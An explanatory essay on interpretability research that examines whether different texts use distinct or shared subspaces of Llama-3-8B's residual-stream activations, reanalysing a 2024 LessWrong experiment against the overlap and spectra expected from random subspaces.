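# Shared and topic-specific subspaces in language model residual activations

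## What would it mean for a model to have shared and topic-specific subspaces?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers that each change it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Llama-3-8B, which Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Those numbers have to encode everything the model computes about the text, including its language, grammar and subject. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, want to know whether different kinds of information occupy different parts of the space of possible vectors. Some parts might be used for every text, and others only for texts about a particular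 topic, such as law or cooking.

### The residual stream

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result. tailcalled (2024), in *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, a post on the forum LessWrong that looked for such a division in Llama-3-8B, writes the step as

output = input + f(input)

where f is whatever the layer computes. The vector at a late layer is therefore the original token vector plus everything that the layers have added since. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, which layers "read" by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" by adding to it. Two kinds of component do the writing. Attention heads move information from one token to another,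 while feed-forward layers (MLPs) work on each token separately.

This design gives some reason to expect a division. An attention head often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to parts of the stream that do not overlap, and what they write stays there until a later layer cancels it. *Talking Heads* describes a small example in GPT-2, where some layers write to a three-dimensional subspace and later layers read from it, as part of a mechanism for suppressing selected items in a context. But the stream has few dimensions compared with the number of neurons that write to it. A single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1.

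They also call the stream "deeply linear", but the computer scientist John Hewitt disputes that this means much. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, he grants that a late vector is a sum of layer contributions, but points out that any layered network can be written that way by giving the last layer a weight of one and the others zero. Researchers would like to be able to add a vector v at layer 10 and find the old activation plus v at layer 20. This fails because every layer in between recomputes its contribution from the altered input through non-linear functions. Even if two kinds of information occupy separate parts of the stream at one layer, the next layer can still mix them.

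Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, are more hopeful. They prove that any feature which a fixed linear read-out recovers must lie in the same part of the space in every context, because the read-out multiplies the activation by a fixed vector w and nothing perpendicular to w can affect the result. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the feature is linearly readable, and one of their own experiments shows that this is not always true. They trained a small transformer on modular division with a non-linear output stage, which reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear classifier on the same activations reached only about 20%. The architecture therefore does not determine whether a given kind of information has a fixed place in the stream, so this has to be measured.

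### Directions, subspaces and overlap

An *activation* is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer. In Llama-3-8B, it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and each of its 4,096 numbers is a *coordinate*. A *direction* is any vector of length one, and usually mixes many coordinates. In theory the coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would give the same model. However, Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that some coordinates do stand out in practice.

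A *subspace* consists of all combinations of a chosen set of directions, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in the set. In three dimensions, for example, let A be the plane of the first two coordinates. Its *projector* P is the matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside A and drops the rest, so P turns (3, 4, 5) into (3, 4, 0). The dropped part, (0, 0, 5), lies in the complement of A. Let B be the tilted plane made from the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Its projector Q turns (3, 4, 5) into (3, 3.84, 5.12).

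The *overlap* of A and B is the trace of PQ, the sum of its diagonal entries. Here it is 1.36. The planes share the first direction, which contributes 1. The second direction of B lies partly in A and contributes 0.6 squared, or 0.36. Identical planes would have an overlap of 2. Two planes in three dimensions always have an overlap of at least 1, because they must share at least one direction. The same minimum applies to any two subspaces whose dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the whole space.

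*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) applies these tools to meaning. It splits a model's space into a concept subspace and the subspace perpendicular to it. The concept subspace has n − 1 dimensions for a concept with n possible values, so grammatical number in English, which is either singular or plural, needs one direction.

### PCA and SVD

Singular value decomposition (SVD) and principal component analysis (PCA) find directions from the data, so researchers don't need to know in advance which ones to look for. SVD takes a table of activations, with one row per token, and finds the direction along which the rows have the largest total squared length. It then repeats the search among directions perpendicular to those already found. PCA does the same after subtracting the average activation, so it ranks directions by how much the data vary along them.

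Subtracting the mean can reverse the ranking of directions. For the two activations (10, 1) and (10, −1), SVD ranks the first coordinate highest because it accounts for 200 of the 202 units of squared length. PCA first subtracts the mean, (10, 0), which leaves all the variance along the second coordinate. tailcalled used SVD without subtracting the mean, so a large constant offset common to all tokens would rank near the top even though it doesn't distinguish one token from another.

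In real models, a handful of directions, sometimes only one, holds most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used centred PCA on ten models and found that the first component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. They attribute this to massive activations, which are huge values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Early feed-forward layers produce these values, which give attention heads a default position to attend to. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first component held 97% of the variance, but only 3% when they excluded the first token of each text, a start marker. With the first token excluded, the figure was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, and 91% in Llama when they ran the model without its start marker.

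The concentration also rises and then falls with depth. In the small model Pythia-160M, the first component accounted for 5% of the variance at the input, 93% a few layers later and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model it stayed at about 5% or less throughout, so training produces the effect.

Variance is therefore a poor guide to content. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) counts a model's effective dimensions as the number of components needed to reach some share of the variance, such as 98%. That may suit the small transformers in that work, but it would give the middle of Qwen-2.5-7B only one dimension. The value along the dominant direction has almost nothing to do with what the text is about, but accurate prediction still depends on it. When Delisle and Tan fixed this value at the overall average in Llama-3.1-8B, the prediction error rose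 from 2.60 to 4.61 nats per token. When they fixed it at the average for each token position, the error stayed at 2.60.

### Superposition

The main reason to doubt that each dimension has one meaning is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, on perpendicular directions, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, with some interference between them.

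A plane can represent five features as long as they are rarely active together. Suppose their directions are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, it also registers at 0.31 on its two neighbours and at −0.81 on the other two, and a simple threshold removes these false readings. But if two features 144 degrees apart are both active at strength 1, each registers at only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them registers at 0.62.

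A high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane does. The post *How much superposition is there* measures interference by finding each direction's largest cosine with any other direction, then averaging these values. For about 16,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, the average is 0.14. It is lower for ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions than for 100,000 in 768, and placing the directions carefully instead of randomly would hardly reduce it.

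Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested for superposition in real models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They examined the output matrix, which turns final activations into token probabilities and has tens of thousands of rows, one per token, but only a few thousand columns. The average squared cosine between rows fell roughly in proportion to 1/width, as their theory of strong superposition predicts. This is good evidence about the output matrix, with tokens standing in for features, but it is suggestive at best for more abstract features in the middle layers. The theory is still developing. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds, again in a toy model, that as a network widens, it goes through a continuous transition from representing some of the features to representing all of them.

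If features outnumber dimensions, most dimensions must contribute to many features, so a search for a single dimension that means "chemistry" will probably fail. Topic-specific subspaces are still possible under this superposition, because the features of one topic could lie together in one subspace and not extend into the others.

### Three pictures

The subspaces could be separate blocks, where each topic has its own dimensions alongside some that every text uses. Suppose activations have five coordinates, the first for grammar, the next two for cooking and the last two for law. A token in a recipe might have the activation (1, 3, −2, 0, 0), and one in a contract (2, 0, 0, 1, 4). Each text uses three dimensions, and the two texts share one of them. Setting the law coordinates to zero doesn't change the recipe's activations. The drawback is that separate blocks use many dimensions. If every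 topic needed 50 of its own, Llama-3-8B would run out after about 80 topics.

All texts may share one subspace, with the topic affecting where in it their activations fall. Suppose the recipe's tokens are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the contract's are (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The sign of the first number separates the topics, but SVD gives the same two directions and singular values for both texts. Their overlap is 2 out of 2, so a comparison of subspaces would show no difference. PCA on each text alone loses even the first direction, because it subtracts the offset that distinguishes the topics, but PCA on the two texts together recovers it as the first component. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) reports a related result, using a method that automatically divides a layer's space into subspaces. At one layer, a 64-dimensional subspace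 seemed to hold longer-range context and the topic or main object of the text, whatever that was, while a 32-dimensional one held position. Several others had no clear interpretation.

A model might have no usable division into shared and topic-specific subspaces, because its features spread over the whole space without regard to topic. For example, the directions for cooking, law and sport might lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Projecting out the cooking direction shortens the other two and leaves them exactly opposed, at (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87), so nobody can remove cooking without disturbing law and sport. tailcalled leaned towards this picture, but allowed that some dimensions must at least be biased towards particular subjects.

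A model could use separate subspaces for some properties of a text and shared ones for others. For example, it could represent the text's language in a separate subspace but use shared directions across topics.

### What "this subspace encodes X" can mean

Saying that a model has a subspace for a property X can mean that X can be read from the subspace, that the subspace contains all of X, or that the model uses the subspace. These claims differ considerably in strength. Suppose a model stores X twice, as +1 or −1 in both the first and the second coordinate, and later layers read only the second. X can be read perfectly from the first coordinate, but that coordinate does not contain all of X, since deleting it leaves a full copy in the second, and the model does not use it.

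The weakest claim is that X *can be read* from a subspace, for example by a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations). *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) found that in the speech model HuBERT, speech sounds could be identified fairly accurately even from a randomly chosen subspace.

Showing that a subspace contains *all* the information about X also requires measuring how much a probe can recover from outside it. Naowarat and colleagues call a probe's accuracy inside the subspace retention and its accuracy outside leakage. They measured both for gender and profession in short biographies encoded by the language model BERT. Logistic regression and LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, each found subspaces from which a probe did as well as from the full vector. Almost no information remained outside the LEACE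 subspace, but much of it remained outside the logistic-regression subspace. Both subspaces "encode gender" in the weak sense, but they are different, so a conclusion about the shape or position of one may not hold for the other. Representations may be much more redundant than this. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites work that found 800 mutually perpendicular vectors, each of which pushes a model towards writing code, though it notes that weak methods may partly explain the result.

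The claim that the model *uses* X from the subspace is causal, so testing it requires changing the activations and observing the output. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding makes use an explicit condition for representation. A pattern of activity must carry information about a property, and the system must use that information for its task. A model can also use information that is hard to read from its activations. Saurez and colleagues trained a modular-division network that answered correctly using activations in which a linear probe found very little.

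## Do different texts use different dimensions of Llama-3-8B?

In May 2024, tailcalled tried to answer this by finding the subspace Llama-3-8B needs for each of several texts, then counting how many dimensions those subspaces share. The post describes a few days of work by a beginner at hands-on interpretability. It calls the outcome "kind of a null result" and limits its claims to this method and model.

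The idea that different texts use different dimensions came from activation engineering, which steers a model by adding a vector to its residual stream. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes a "wedding" vector that turns GPT-2-XL's completions towards weddings. If directions carry topics, a text on one topic might need only some of those directions. The directions need not line up with the model's coordinates. The wedding effect grew unevenly as more of the vector's 1,600 coordinates were included, and for one prompt it was stronger with the first 1,120 than with all of them. Many coordinates may therefore contribute to the topic.

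### Finding the subspace for one text

The test starts from a prompt and the model's own continuation of it. In the main example, the prompt was "I believe the meaning of life is", and Llama continued with repetitive sentences about being happy. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the text, collect the vectors from all 32 layers and all T tokens, and stack them into a matrix M with 32T rows and 4,096 columns.

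2. Apply SVD, which writes M as USV. The rows of V are the directions, and the diagonal of S holds their singular values, which measure the data's length along each one.

3. Keep the top n directions. Their projector is Pₙ = VᵀC(n)V, where C(n) is a diagonal matrix with n ones followed by zeros.

4. Change every layer's step to output = input + f(input)Pₙ, so that the layer adds only the part of its update inside the subspace. The original token vectors stay as they were.

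5. Measure how probable the modified model finds the text, and search for the n at which the text becomes as probable as it was without the projection.

With n = 4,096, the projector changes nothing. As n shrinks, the model loses more of each update, and the text generally becomes less probable. A binary search looks for the crossing point by repeatedly testing the middle of the range and keeping the half that should contain it. For the meaning-of-life text, the crossing came at n = 1,886, or 46% of the dimensions, so tailcalled treats the top 1,886 directions as the subspace that this text uses.

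This is a narrow sense of "uses". At each step, the model receives the correct preceding tokens and only has to assign enough probability to the correct next token. It could do this even if the probabilities it assigned to all the other tokens changed.

### What the projected model wrote

To see whether the subspace held anything meaningful, tailcalled used the projected model to generate a new continuation of the prompt. The text stayed on topic but was ungrammatical. It began "to find happy. We is the meaning of life." and went on with fragments about being happy.

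The prompt alone might have kept the model on topic, so a second run had no prompt. Without projection, Llama usually started with "Question:" and a garbled maths problem. With projection, it wrote "Question is a single thing to find" and then returned to the topic of being happy. This is better evidence that the subspace favours the original text, but it doesn't show whether the subspace favours the text's topic or its wording. The original contains the sentence "It is the only way to be happy" twice, and the projected model produced close copies of it. Other subspaces worked less well without a prompt. One from a text about relativity led to a physics question, but those from a congratulatory message and a translation exercise led mostly to strings of "the".

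The grammar may have broken because the projection removed grammatical skills that this particular text didn't need. The next step was to identify the dimensions that most texts use, so that tailcalled could keep those and narrow down only the topic-specific ones.

### Overlap between four texts

The first comparison used four texts. The meaning-of-life text needed 1,886 dimensions, a list of English words with French translations needed 2,518, a message congratulating a team on a launch needed 2,696, and an explanation of relativity needed 3,329. The average was 64% of the space.

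For each pair, tailcalled calculated the overlap, trace(PQ), as the squared length of the product of the two projectors. In every case, the overlap was within about 1% of the product of the two subspaces' sizes divided by 4,096. For the meaning-of-life and relativity texts, this formula gives 1,886 × 3,329 / 4,096, or about 1,533 shared dimensions. Two subspaces of these sizes must share at least 1,119 dimensions and could share as many as 1,886.

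The rule is what we would expect if each text used a random subspace, which explains the post's title. tailcalled found this hard to believe, since being in English should make the texts share more directions than random subspaces would, and having different subjects should make them share fewer. But both effects could exist without changing the total, because extra sharing in some directions can cancel out reduced sharing in others.

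The 3,329 dimensions reported for the relativity text are also more than the post's method should produce. The text has about 75 tokens, so by the post's description M has about 2,400 rows, which span at most 2,400 dimensions. If M had held all the updates that the projector acts on, keeping its full span would have left the model's run on this text unchanged, and the search could not have gone on to 3,329. The cause is probably a bug the author noticed during the work, which left the feed-forward updates out of the SVD, so that the directions came from attention alone. The post gives the same figure of 1,886 as the run with the bug. Once the search had used up the directions in M, it could only add ones with a singular value of zero, whose order is arbitrary. Up to about 1,000 of the relativity text's 3,329 dimensions may be of this kind.

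The omission matters because attention and feed-forward updates differ a lot. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million vectors of each type from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B. They deleted each type completely, then restored its directions one at a time, largest first. Undoing 99% of the damage to the model's predictions took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs and 95.3% for feed-forward outputs. Directions taken from attention outputs are therefore a poor guide to feed-forward outputs.

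### Looking for rarely used dimensions

Pairwise totals could not show whether some directions were common to all the texts and others specific to one, so tailcalled stacked the directions kept for each of the four texts into one matrix and applied SVD again. Each squared singular value is a count of how many texts use a direction, though not always a whole number. For the two tilted planes in the earlier example, which share one direction and meet at an angle in the other, the squared singular values are 2, 1.6 and 0.4. The first direction lies in both planes, and the last has only 20% of its squared length in each.

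The four-text spectrum had no step in it, as it should have if the model had separate blocks of dimensions for grammar and for each topic. With separate blocks, some values would be 2 (used by all four texts) and others 1 (used by one). The highest measured value was 2, and those in the middle were around 1.6, which is the square root of 4 × 64%. The least-used direction was used about one eighth as much as the most-used, or the equivalent of half a text out of four.

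With only four texts, this low value could have been a fluke. tailcalled estimated that about 1,200 texts would measure how often each dimension is used with an error of at most about 10%, and had Llama generate texts without prompts overnight. It produced 1,291, most of them maths problems. The singular values for this set ranged from about 36, the maximum possible for 1,291 texts, down to about 25. Since 25 squared is 625, even the least-used direction counted as used by about half of the texts. tailcalled took this as evidence that Llama-3-8B "has no domain-specific dimensions", but accepted that some dimensions must be biased towards certain domains, because activation engineering would not work otherwise.

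The texts were mostly maths, so a direction that the model needed only for cooking should have had a value close to zero. No direction did, which is evidence against directions of this kind. But this holds only if the subspaces are a good record of what each text needs and random subspaces would give different figures. The post does not calculate the figures for random subspaces. The test also could not have identified directions specific to maths, because nearly every text would have used them, so they would have looked general. A value of 625 could mean that half the texts use a direction and half do not, or that the direction lies about half inside every text's subspace.

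In contrast, a later paper that also studied Llama-3-8B, *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026), trained probes to read relations in several semantic domains and found that their subspaces were largely disjoint, except for some overlap between spatial relations and order. It measured overlap with a score that is 0 when two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when the smaller lies inside the larger. Both results can be right, because the probes were trained to find a few directions from which a chosen property can be read, while tailcalled looked for everything the model needs to predict a text, including its grammar, punctuation and position.

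### Possible explanations

tailcalled offers three explanations. One is superposition: the model has so few dimensions for what it must store that it exploits all of them. Wang and colleagues did find that the residual stream in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B needs 96.9% of its dimensions to pass their 99% test, so the model has little room to spare. However, they measured this on a broad collection of web text. If each topic had its own block of dimensions, such a collection would still need nearly all of them, so the figure cannot tell the two possibilities apart.

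Another is that directions mean different things at different layers, and stacking all 32 layers blurs them together. Some evidence for this had appeared four months earlier in *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), which shrinks models by deleting the directions along which activations are smallest. Ashkboos and colleagues had planned to use one set of directions for the whole network, but found that activations in different blocks "were not aligned" and gave each block its own set. Even with separate sets, deleting 10% of the directions in Llama-2-7B raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5.47 to 5.89, and deleting 30% raised it to 8.12. Separating the layers would probably make the test cleaner, but it is unlikely to show that the model as a whole needs only a small subspace.

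Some directions do seem to keep their role across layers. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, also stacked all tokens and layers into one matrix, for six models including Llama-3.1-8B, using short exercises such as matching countries to capitals. Along a few components, they could predict an answer word's coordinate from the coordinates of the question word and the separator before the answer. These components tended to be the same across layers. Pooling layers can therefore find structure that the layers share, at least for prompts with a fixed format.

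The last explanation is that the model has learned general reasoning methods that apply to every text, instead of memorising facts and procedures subject by subject. This is the most interesting of the three, but the test gives it little specific support, because a model with thousands of memorised facts in superposition would also use most of its dimensions for every text.

### The choices behind the test

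In the post, tailcalled admits that several choices in the method could have gone differently. The method ranks directions by size, although a small direction may matter more to the output than a large one. In *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) estimated how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in each direction, then removed directions that were both small and unimportant by this measure. They scored the damage by the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after removal. Removing 10% of the directions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a divergence of 0.75 when they ranked by size alone and 0.40 when they included sensitivity. A better ranking would therefore probably have given tailcalled different subspaces. The author had tried ranking directions by the effect of deleting each one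 separately, which misses how directions act together, and the model then needed more of them to recover.

KL divergence would probably have been a better target than the probability of the text, a possibility the post also raises. The model assigned the original text the same probability as before under the 1,886-dimensional projection, but it could no longer write a grammatical sentence. A test based on KL divergence would have detected that damage and probably kept more dimensions.

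The remaining choice was to treat each direction as either used or unused, which makes the answer depend heavily on the cut-off. Lee and Vijayan found that 30 principal components held 40% to 90% of the variance in their activations, after scaling each vector to length one and subtracting the mean. A cut-off based on variance could give a subspace of a few dozen dimensions, while one based on the text's probability gives thousands. A graded measure would distinguish directions that matter slightly for a text from those that matter a lot, and a bias towards particular topics might show up in that difference.

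In the comments, tailcalled proposes a way to separate shared from unshared parts. If one text uses subspaces X and Y, and another uses Y and Z, then subtracting the second text's projector from the first's leaves the projector onto X minus the projector onto Z. The eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues span X, and removing X from the first text's subspace leaves the shared part, Y. This is exact when the three subspaces are perpendicular to each other. For the two tilted planes, the difference has eigenvalues of 0.8, 0 and −0.8 instead of 1, 0 and −1, so the method counts part of what the planes share as unshared. The overlaps in Llama look much more like the tilted case.

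All four comments under the post are by its author, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. tailcalled considered repeating the test on Llama-3-70B, on longer texts and on each layer separately. A later post, *Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability*, argues that what a network learns about the world has "no reason to be concentrated in any one spot" of its weights or activations. One commenter disagreed about activations, arguing that if several later computations depend on recognising the same situation, training should favour a single representation that they can all use, rather than many incomplete copies.

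## Would random subspaces have given the same result?

Random subspaces would have given mostly the same result for the four texts, but not for the 1,291 generated texts, where they would have given a much narrower spread of usage than tailcalled found. The post does not calculate what random subspaces would give in either case, but its published figures are enough to do so.

### The overlap of two random subspaces

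A random subspace is one for which every orientation is equally likely. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, describes a simple way to make one with r dimensions: draw r vectors whose entries are independent normal random numbers, and take all their combinations. No direction has an advantage over any other, so the average of the projector P over all orientations is the identity matrix multiplied by r/H, where H is 4,096 for Llama-3-8B. If Q is the projector of a second subspace with q dimensions, then

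average of trace(PQ) = (r/H) × trace(Q) = rq/H

This is the product rule that tailcalled found. Only one of the two subspaces has to be random for it to hold.

To judge an error of 1%, we also need to know how far the overlap strays from its average by chance. Ait Haddou (2026), in *Readout Orientation Controls Measurement-Accessible Quantum Tangent Geometry*, gives a formula for the overlap between a random subspace and any fixed distribution of variance. The paper is about quantum circuits, but the formula is pure geometry. If the variance is spread evenly over a q-dimensional subspace, it becomes

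variance of trace(PQ) = 2r(H − r)q(H − q) / (H²(H − 1)(H + 2))

Two random subspaces that each take up 64% of the space, or 2,621 dimensions, have an expected overlap of 1,677 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.33. The overlap would almost never differ from that expected value by even two dimensions. A 1% difference would be about 17 dimensions, or 50 standard deviations.

Taken literally, the 1% errors rule out random subspaces, but I would not rely much on them. The post gives "around 1%" as one rounded figure for all six pairs, and I can't tell from its text whether the overlaps were too large or too small. It is more useful to ask how much real structure could be present with an error of that size.

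### What the overlap test could miss

Suppose that every text uses the same s dimensions, perhaps for English grammar, and picks its remaining r − s dimensions at random from the rest of the space. Two texts then overlap in s + (r − s)²/(H − s) dimensions. Subtracting the r²/H expected by chance leaves an excess of

s(H − r)² / (H(H − s))

With r = 2,621, 100 shared dimensions add only 13 to the overlap, or 0.8%, and adding 1% takes about 126. The effect is small because random subspaces of this size would already contain most of any shared part. If each text used only 200 dimensions, the same 100 shared dimensions would raise the overlap from 10 to about 102.

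Statisticians face the same difficulty when they look for what two datasets have in common. *A spectral method for multi-view subspace learning using the product of projections* (Sergazinov, Taeb and Gaynanova, 2024) counts a direction as shared only if the two subspaces align along it more closely than chance allows. For two random subspaces of 410 dimensions, a tenth of Llama's space, the closest alignment has a cosine of about 0.6, so a shared direction, with a cosine of 1, stands out. Two subspaces of 2,621 dimensions must have at least 1,146 dimensions in common, and Aubrun's paper confirms that random ones have exactly this minimum. At that size, perfect alignment is not evidence of a shared function, so no alignment threshold can separate real sharing from chance.

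The test is better at detecting dimensions that neither text uses. If 500 dimensions served only subjects that neither text mentions, each text's 2,621 dimensions would have to lie within the remaining 3,596. The two subspaces would then overlap in about 1,910 dimensions, 14% more than the product rule predicts. Even 41 such dimensions would raise the overlap by 1%. Agreement with the product rule is therefore some evidence against large blocks reserved for other subjects, provided that the measured subspaces contain only the dimensions each text uses.

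Overlap can also be close to the random value when a signal has strong structure. Ait Haddou simulated circuits of 12 quantum bits and found that a standard set of 12 measurements captured 0.27% of a signal, almost the same as the 0.29% expected from 12 random directions. But 12 directions fitted to the signal captured 3.1% of it on fresh data, so the signal had preferred directions that the standard measurements did not align with.

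### The spectrum of four texts

When tailcalled stacked the directions from four texts and applied SVD, the squared singular values were the eigenvalues of the sum of the four projectors. *Free probability*, a branch of mathematics that describes large random matrices, gives the distribution of these values for random subspaces. According to a formula in *Random positive operator valued measures* (2019), a paper on quantum measurement, N random projectors that each keep a share p of a very large space have a sum whose eigenvalues lie between

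Np + 1 − 2p − 2√((N − 1)p(1 − p)) and Np + 1 − 2p + 2√((N − 1)p(1 − p))

(Some values of N and p also give eigenvalues at exactly 0 or N, but the ones here do not.) With N = 4 and p = 0.64, the limits are 0.62 and 3.94, so the singular values should run from 0.79 to 1.99. Using the four actual sizes instead of their average narrows this range only slightly, to 0.80–1.98.

The measured values ranged from about 0.7 to 2. The 0.7 comes from tailcalled's rough estimate that the least-used direction was used an eighth as much as the most-used one. Random subspaces therefore reproduce the four-text spectrum well, including its lack of a step. They also explain why even the least-used direction counted as half a text.

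This agreement doesn't exclude shared directions. A direction that all four texts use has a singular value of exactly 2, and the highest singular values from random subspaces reach 1.99, so a hundred shared directions would be almost invisible on the plot. *Angle-based joint and individual variation explained* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) uses the same stacking step in its method, AJIVE, but also simulates random subspaces of the same sizes to measure how much alignment occurs by chance. By that standard, a direction in tailcalled's data would need a squared singular value above about 3.94, out of a maximum of 4, to count as shared. If each text used 10% of the space, the threshold would be only 2.24.

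Stacking the directions was still a better choice than stacking the activations. *Estimating shared subspace with AJIVE* (2025) shows that SVD on stacked raw data can fail to recover the shared subspace, even without noise, if each dataset also has a component of its own.

The smooth spectrum rules out a simple model in which each text's dimensions are picked independently at random from a common list. tailcalled explained the typical singular value of 1.6 as if this model held, supposing that each dimension has a 64% chance of being picked. The model would also satisfy the product rule, with a standard deviation of about 15 dimensions, so errors of 1% would be unremarkable. But each dimension would belong to a whole number of texts, so the singular values could only be 0, 1, 1.41, 1.73 or 2. With the four actual sizes, about 55 dimensions would belong to none of the texts and about 620 to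 all four.

Random subspaces behave differently because each one has its own tilted set of axes. *Freely Independent Coin Tosses, Standard Young Tableaux, and the Kesten-McKay Law* (Arenas Longoria and Mingo, 2020) builds random matrices for p = 1/2 and describes them as "freely independent coin tosses". For general p, *Conditional expectations through Boolean cumulants and subordination* (2019) calls the resulting distribution free binomial. The subspaces from the four texts look like these free coin tosses. If Llama has a list of meaningful dimensions, the measured subspaces do not line up with it.

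### The spectrum of 1,291 texts

With more texts, chance differences between directions average out. If 1,291 random subspaces each took up 64% of the space, the singular values would all lie between 28.1 and 29.3, and the plot would be nearly flat. The values tailcalled found ran from 25 to about 36.

The comparison doesn't depend on the figure of 64%, which came from the other four texts. Dividing the squared singular values by 1,291 gives each direction's *inclusion rate*, the share of texts that use it. Under the random model, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is at most

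4√((N − 1)p(1 − p)) / N

which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.056. The observed rates ran from 0.48 to about 1, a gap more than nine times as wide. Letting the subspaces differ in size doesn't help, since that only narrows the predicted range.

These limits are exact only for infinitely large matrices, but the matrix Bernstein inequality in *User-friendly tail bounds for sums of random matrices* (2010) applies to finite ones. At least one end of the observed range must be 0.25 or more away from the average rate, whatever that rate is. For 1,291 independent random subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, the inequality implies that the probability of such a deviation is below one in 10⁵⁰. The subspaces in the post's larger experiment were therefore not random, so the post's title is wrong about that experiment.

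The top of the range shows that at least one direction appears in nearly every text, but not how many do, and the author did not save the individual values. Some of these directions may reflect only a constant offset common to all tokens, rather than anything to do with English or reasoning. SVD without centring would pick up such an offset in every text.

### Why the two spectra differ

A simple identity connects the inclusion rates to the pairwise overlaps. Let A be the average projector over all the texts a model might produce. Its eigenvalues are the inclusion rates, with mean p. For two texts drawn independently, the average overlap is trace(A²), the sum of the squared rates. A sum of squares equals H times the squared mean plus H times the variance, so

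average overlap − Hp² = H × variance of the inclusion rates

The first term, Hp², is the overlap expected by chance under the product rule. The other term is a variance, which cannot be negative, so independently drawn texts overlap on average at least as much as random subspaces do. Reduced sharing between subjects can cancel the extra sharing only in pairs chosen to differ, as tailcalled's four texts were.

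The identity also shows that a 1% error is compatible with a wide range of rates. At p = 0.64, a 1% excess corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.064 in the rates. If the rates were spread evenly from 0.48 to 1, the excess would be about 91 dimensions, or 4%, which tailcalled should have noticed. But if 100 directions had a rate of 1 and the rest had 0.63, the excess would be the 13 dimensions calculated earlier. A small group of shared directions could therefore produce the high values in the large run and still leave the pairwise overlaps close to the product rule.

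The generated texts were mostly maths problems, and texts so similar in format probably share more directions than the four prompts did. Without the overlaps between generated texts, readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the choice of texts.

### Does Llama have no topic-specific dimensions?

tailcalled's argument against topic-specific dimensions rests on the lowest inclusion rate, 0.48, being far from zero. But this assumes that a text's measured subspace leaves out the directions that the text doesn't use, and for short texts it may not.

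For example, about 929 of the relativity text's 3,329 dimensions were padding. The search took them in arbitrary order from the roughly 1,696 dimensions that the text's own vectors did not span. If that order was effectively random, a direction that the text never used would still count as 55% used.

The same thing could have happened in the large run. The post doesn't give the lengths of the generated texts or the sizes of their subspaces, but the one generated text it prints is about as long as the relativity text. If a typical generated text supplied 2,400 vectors and needed 3,220 dimensions, a direction that no text used would have an inclusion rate of 0.48, which is the observed minimum. This is only a possible explanation, but until somebody rules it out, the minimum is not good evidence that Llama lacks topic-specific dimensions. The same padding also weakens the pairwise-overlap evidence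 against reserved blocks, at least for pairs that include the relativity text.

Any directions specific to maths would be at the top of the range instead, since most of the sample was maths. Pooling the layers could hide topic-specific dimensions even in long and varied texts. Suppose a text used only 82 dimensions at each layer, 2% of the space, but a different 82 at every layer. Over 32 layers these would add up to 2,624 dimensions, or 64%. A direction might also carry information about cooking at layer 10 and punctuation at layer 20. Every text would then use it at some layer, so its pooled inclusion rate would be 1 even though it is specific to cooking at layer 10.

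A fairer test would take several long texts on each of several known topics, analyze each layer separately, and compare same-topic pairs with different-topic pairs. Anything common to all English text would then affect both groups equally. Smaller subspaces would make the comparison far more sensitive. With 410 dimensions per text, random subspaces overlap in 41, and 50 shared topic directions would double this to 82. With 2,621 dimensions per text, the same 50 directions would add less than 7 to an overlap of 1,677.

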